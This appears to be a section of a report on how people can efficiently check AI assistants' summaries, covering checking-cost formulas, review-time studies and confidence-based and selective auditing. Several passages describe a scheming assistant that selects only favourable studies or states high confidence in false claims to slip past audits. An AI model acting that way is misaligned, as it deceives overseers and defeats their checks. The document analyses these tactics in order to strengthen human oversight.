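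Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could translate 93% of phrases itself, but its best summary helped the weaker model only about as much as 15 examples did. An assistant that is good at research may therefore explain it poorly.

Overseers usually have to judge research rather than produce it, so the researchers also tested how well models could check translations. They wrote one correct translation of each phrase and one that broke a single grammar rule. Gemma judged up to 77% of the translations correctly with a summary, more than with all 100 examples. Longer summaries made its own translations worse but did not harm its checking. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not use the summary to translate, but it judged 64% of translations correctly with the summary, compared with 51% with only the glossary. One likely reason is that a checker needs to notice only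 one broken rule, while a translator has to apply every relevant rule correctly.

These results support giving a non-expert a good summary even when the full evidence is available. The manager might learn little from the tables in five brake trials alone, but could understand a clear account of how the trials differed and use that account to read the tables. The best translation result also came from using the summary and the examples together.

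### An assistant that selects its findings

The researchers limit their conclusion to assistants that are not scheming against the overseer. The strong model in their experiment was trying to help, and the weaker model could not independently tell a true rule from a false one. A scheming assistant could use the same skill to make a false account clear and convincing. The researchers also warn that even an honest summary may leave out rare but important findings.

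An example shows how much the choice of findings matters. Suppose the manager thinks brake sensors are equally likely to be useful or useless. Each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if they are useful and a 30% chance if they are useless. The assistant accurately describes five studies, all favourable.

If the assistant drew the five studies at random, the results are (0.8/0.3)⁵, or about 135, times as likely if the sensors are useful as if they are useless, so the manager should be more than 99% sure that they are useful. But the assistant may have searched 20 studies for five favourable ones. It would almost always find five if the sensors were useful, and 76% of the time if they were useless, so the manager should then be only about 57% sure. The summary could be the same in both cases, and checking its citations would not show which method the assistant used.

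The manager can test a summary by using it to predict evidence that the assistant did not choose. The researchers similarly suggest measuring how well a person can predict the results of the original papers from the summary alone. A colleague could draw ten studies at random from a complete list, hide their results and ask the manager to predict them. If the summary described only favourable studies and half of the others were unfavourable, the manager would soon make wrong predictions.

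This test, like reading random pages of the supplier's file, will probably miss a rare finding, such as a single study in which the sensors made drivers neglect their brakes. The manager would be more likely to find that study by searching directly for reports of harm.

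## What does checking cost, and where should the effort go?

Tracing figures to their sources, reading random pages and searching for reports of harm all take time, and no manager can do all of this for every report. A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is false, *c* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *H* is the harm the overseer would then avoid, and *k* is the cost of the check. *H* and *k* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time.

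Suppose the summary of the supplier's file contains 40 claims, two of them false, and each claim takes six minutes to check. If the manager knows nothing else about the claims, *p* is 2/40, or 5%. A manager who notices 90% of the false claims they check should then check any claim that, if false, would do more harm than losing 6 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about 133, minutes. The manager should therefore check the claim that the brakes passed inspection, because an error there could do far more harm than that, but not the warehouse address, which would take only ten minutes to correct later.

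| What the manager checks | Time | Result if the manager misses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 claims | 4 hours | Finds both false claims |
| Five claims at random | 30 minutes | Finds at least one false claim 24% of the time |
| The two claims on which the decision rests | 12 minutes | Settles those two claims and no others |

The 12-minute check is the best use of time if the manager has correctly identified the claims that matter. The same rule applies to questions the summary doesn't mention, such as whether any lorry failed a brake test. For these questions, *p* is the probability that the file contains an answer that would change the decision.

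### How long checks take

The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues give some measured speeds.

| Round | Sentences | Help from the AI | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 611 on which the AI was less confident | None for one group, various kinds for nine | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up | The same 611 | Search results and quotations | 14.8 | 4.1 |
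| Last | All 1,918 | None for one group, various kinds for three | 13.0 | 4.6 |

Comparing times within the second round is a fairer way to measure how much the AI's help slowed people down than comparing the first two rows, because the second round used harder sentences. Within that round, every kind of help increased the time per sentence. Search results alone increased it most, perhaps because they gave raters the most to read. Harder sentences don't fully explain the slowdown across rounds, since the last round used the full set again and was the slowest.

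At these speeds, checking 40 claims would take 1.6 to 3.1 hours. The raters judged single sentences with a search engine, so six minutes is a reasonable allowance for a claim about a 200-page file.

Spending longer on checking does not always improve it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments with and without two kinds of AI help on eight sets of tasks. People took much longer with some combinations of task and help, but large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

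Larger pieces of work take longer to review. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a finished one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses these figures to show how review limits the time AI can save. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, so an expert who reviews every draft can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one working without AI (404 / (4.5 + 109)). OpenAI announced that models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counted only the model's time.

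For code, the best measurements come from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial followed 16 developers through 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random selection of them. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

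In METR's study of developers using AI tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. Overseers' impressions of how much time AI saves them after they check its work may be just as unreliable. According to Lijo, METR's follow-up later that year found that returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned that the sample might be unrepresentative.

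More recent figures on review are weaker. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, the time these developers spent reviewing code had grown several times faster than their individual productivity.

### When to stop looking

The rule for single claims treats a check as something the overseer either does or doesn't do. In practice, people also decide how long to spend looking for errors in a draft. Lijo models this with a result from the theory of search. If a draft contains a serious error, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

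1 − *e*^(−*t*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let *q* be the probability that the draft contains a serious error. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as (*qH*/*κ*)*e*^(−*t*/*κ*) is more than 1, so the best time to stop is

*t* = *κ* ln(*qH*/*κ*).

If *qH* is less than *κ*, no amount of checking is worthwhile. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with it if nobody catches it. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes.

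| Chance of a serious error in the draft | Average time to find it | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 minutes | None | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 5 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 2.5 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 0.42% |

A better assistant saves the overseer time, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until it is good enough to need no checking. Making errors easier to find saves time and also reduces the number that get through. If adding a page number to each claim halves the time needed to find an error, the manager in the last row spends about a third less time and lets through half as many errors.

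The constant 0.85% depends on a search that could go on forever, but a manager is finished after checking all 40 claims. The exact times also depend on the formula for finding errors. Lijo's other main result, which holds more generally, is that overseers who trust an assistant too much work faster and let more errors through.

Suppose the true chance of an error is 10%, but the manager believes it is 1%. The manager stops checking after less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts still contain an error. Stopping early saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes on average once someone has dealt with the additional errors. Being too suspicious by the same factor would waste only about seven minutes.

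Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up each of the nine figures in a financial brief. Thirty per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer checked almost everything and no errors got through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs kept their wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief, so the remaining errors all came from skipped checks.

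The test used one AI model, so it is only indirect evidence about people. But an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in consultants on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 finished in 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them were right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it finished in 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

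### Why people skip checks

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, because people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefits. In its experiments, when a task was hard to do alone, people used the AI's explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers. They used the explanations less and accepted more wrong answers if the explanations were hard to understand. Bonuses for correct work also reduced overreliance.

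The effect of money has not held up in every study. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the bonus did not prevent overreliance, and it made raters slower without significantly raising their average accuracy.

The cost-benefit account also explains why overseers can be careless even in a careful organisation. The person who checks bears *k*, but someone else often suffers most of *H*. A manager who skips the brake records saves six minutes, while the drivers face the risk. The manager also has to guess *p*, and will guess too low if nobody has been looking for errors.

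Making checks easier is therefore more promising than telling people to be careful. Easy access may be one reason most participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment opened every document. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim should save more time than a link to a 200-page file, although the assistant would still choose which sentence to link.

### Using the assistant's confidence

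If an assistant states how confident it is in each claim, the overseer can check the least certain ones first. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated how much work this would save on tasks typical of regulated financial firms, such as extracting terms from fund documents. Ahuja ran AI tools on six kinds of task but did not observe any firms or human reviewers.

The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. When a tool gave no confidence levels, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check everything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer had to check 49% of the output, and the errors left on new cases stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 combinations of task and model. Having the tool check its own work lowered the share to be checked to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of the 20 combinations,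 and the tool took 2.3 times as long as the plain version.

Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real company filings, the confidence levels were barely better than guessing at separating right claims from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5. A manager reading a summary should therefore not expect the confidence levels to halve the work.

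*Selective auditing* adds a safeguard for cases in which confidence is unreliable. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, designed it for long streams of AI decisions. The overseer sets a target, for example that no more than 10% of the AI's errors should go unchecked. The simplest version works as follows:

1. A person checks every item with confidence below a threshold.
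2. The person also checks each remaining item with a small fixed probability, such as 5%.
3. If one of these random checks finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so the person checks more items.
4. If a check below the threshold finds an error, the threshold falls slightly.

The adjustments are unequal because a 5% sample includes only about one in 20 confident errors, so each one found represents many that were missed. With a 10% target, a confident error found in the sample raises the threshold 170 times as much as a low-confidence error lowers it.

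Let *α* be the target, *γ* the probability of a random check, *η* the step size that scales the adjustments, and *n* the expected number of errors in the stream. The share of errors that go unchecked then differs from *α* by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*.

This holds no matter how poorly the confidence levels match reality. But it assumes that the person catches every error they examine, and it is useful only when there are many errors. If *η* is 0.01 and *γ* is 5%, the margin is 120/*n*. A stream with 2,400 errors would come within five percentage points of the target. For a report with two errors, the margin is 60, or 6,000 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

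In tests of three methods on safety screening, interview coding and data labelling, the share of errors that went unchecked was generally close to the target, though two methods slightly exceeded it on one safety benchmark. All three needed fewer checks than random auditing, which has to cover 90% of items to meet a 10% target.

An assistant's confidence can also help an overseer estimate how often the assistant is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the auditors' method of stratification, grouping by confidence and weighting each group's result by its size. Suppose an assistant is confident about 900 claims, of which 2% are false, and unsure about 100, of which 30% are false. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. A manager who checked only the 100 unsure claims would find 30 errors and miss 18.

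The method works even if the confidence levels are wrong, because it uses them only to form groups. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimating the model's accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got more checks, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

They also tested whether an AI judge could replace some of the human checks. People still have to measure how often the judge is wrong, and that can take more checks than the judge saves. Only six of 56 pairings of a judge with another model reduced the number of human checks on the text benchmark, and none did on questions with images.

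### When the assistant is confident and wrong

All of these methods save effort by checking confident claims less often, but a misleading assistant may be most confident in its misleading claims. A deceptive assistant can report 99% confidence in its false claim about the brakes.

Shi and colleagues found a related problem in AI systems making ordinary mistakes. They collected human and AI answers to the same questions and tested three ways of choosing between them. One method relied on how consistently the AI answered a question when asked five times. The other two had an AI choose based on the question's content. On tasks about deception and unsafe actions, all three methods missed about 59% of the cases in which people could have corrected the AI, compared with 3–4% on the other tasks. In 39 cases involving unsafe tasks, Claude Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so its apparent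 confidence was as high as possible and the correct human answer was not used.

The random checks in selective auditing are a partial answer. Over a long stream, confident errors raise the threshold until a person examines most of them. But this can require many more checks. Gibbs and colleagues proved that if even one error has the highest confidence level, no method of this kind can guarantee skipping more than a share *α* of the checks, the target, under the worst possible sequence of errors. With a 10% target, the method is guaranteed to skip no more than 10% of the checks, which is no better than random auditing. A deceptive assistant can therefore remove the guaranteed advantage over random auditing, but it can't hide a large share of its errors indefinitely from an overseer who keeps sampling.

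The manager with a single report can combine targeted and random checks on a smaller scale. The plan in the next table takes 80 minutes, a third of the time needed to check all 40 claims, and includes reading some of the file to look for omissions.

| Part of the check | Time | What it is good at catching | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two claims on which the decision rests | 12 minutes | A false claim that could do serious harm, however confident the assistant is | False claims elsewhere |
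| The three claims with the lowest confidence | 18 minutes | Honest mistakes about which the assistant is unsure | Confident errors |
| Five random claims from the other 35 | 30 minutes | A pattern of confident errors, accidental or deliberate | A single false claim |
| Ten random pages of the file | 20 minutes | Omissions that affect much of the file | One decisive letter |

Checking five random claims offers little protection for this particular report. If one of the 35 claims is false, the five checks will include it only 14% of the time. The benefit builds up over many reports. If the assistant puts one confident false claim among the 35 in each of 20 reports, the manager has a 95% chance of checking at least one of the false claims. If they notice only 60% of the false claims they check, their chance of catching at least one is 83%.

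The manager should record the results of the random checks separately. Combining them with the results for low-confidence claims would make the assistant look less accurate than it is, and leaving them out would hide its confident errors. The random checks also give a better estimate of *p* for the next report. If they show that 20% of confident claims are false instead of 5%, a six-minute check is justified when a false claim would cause about 33 minutes of harm, rather than 133.
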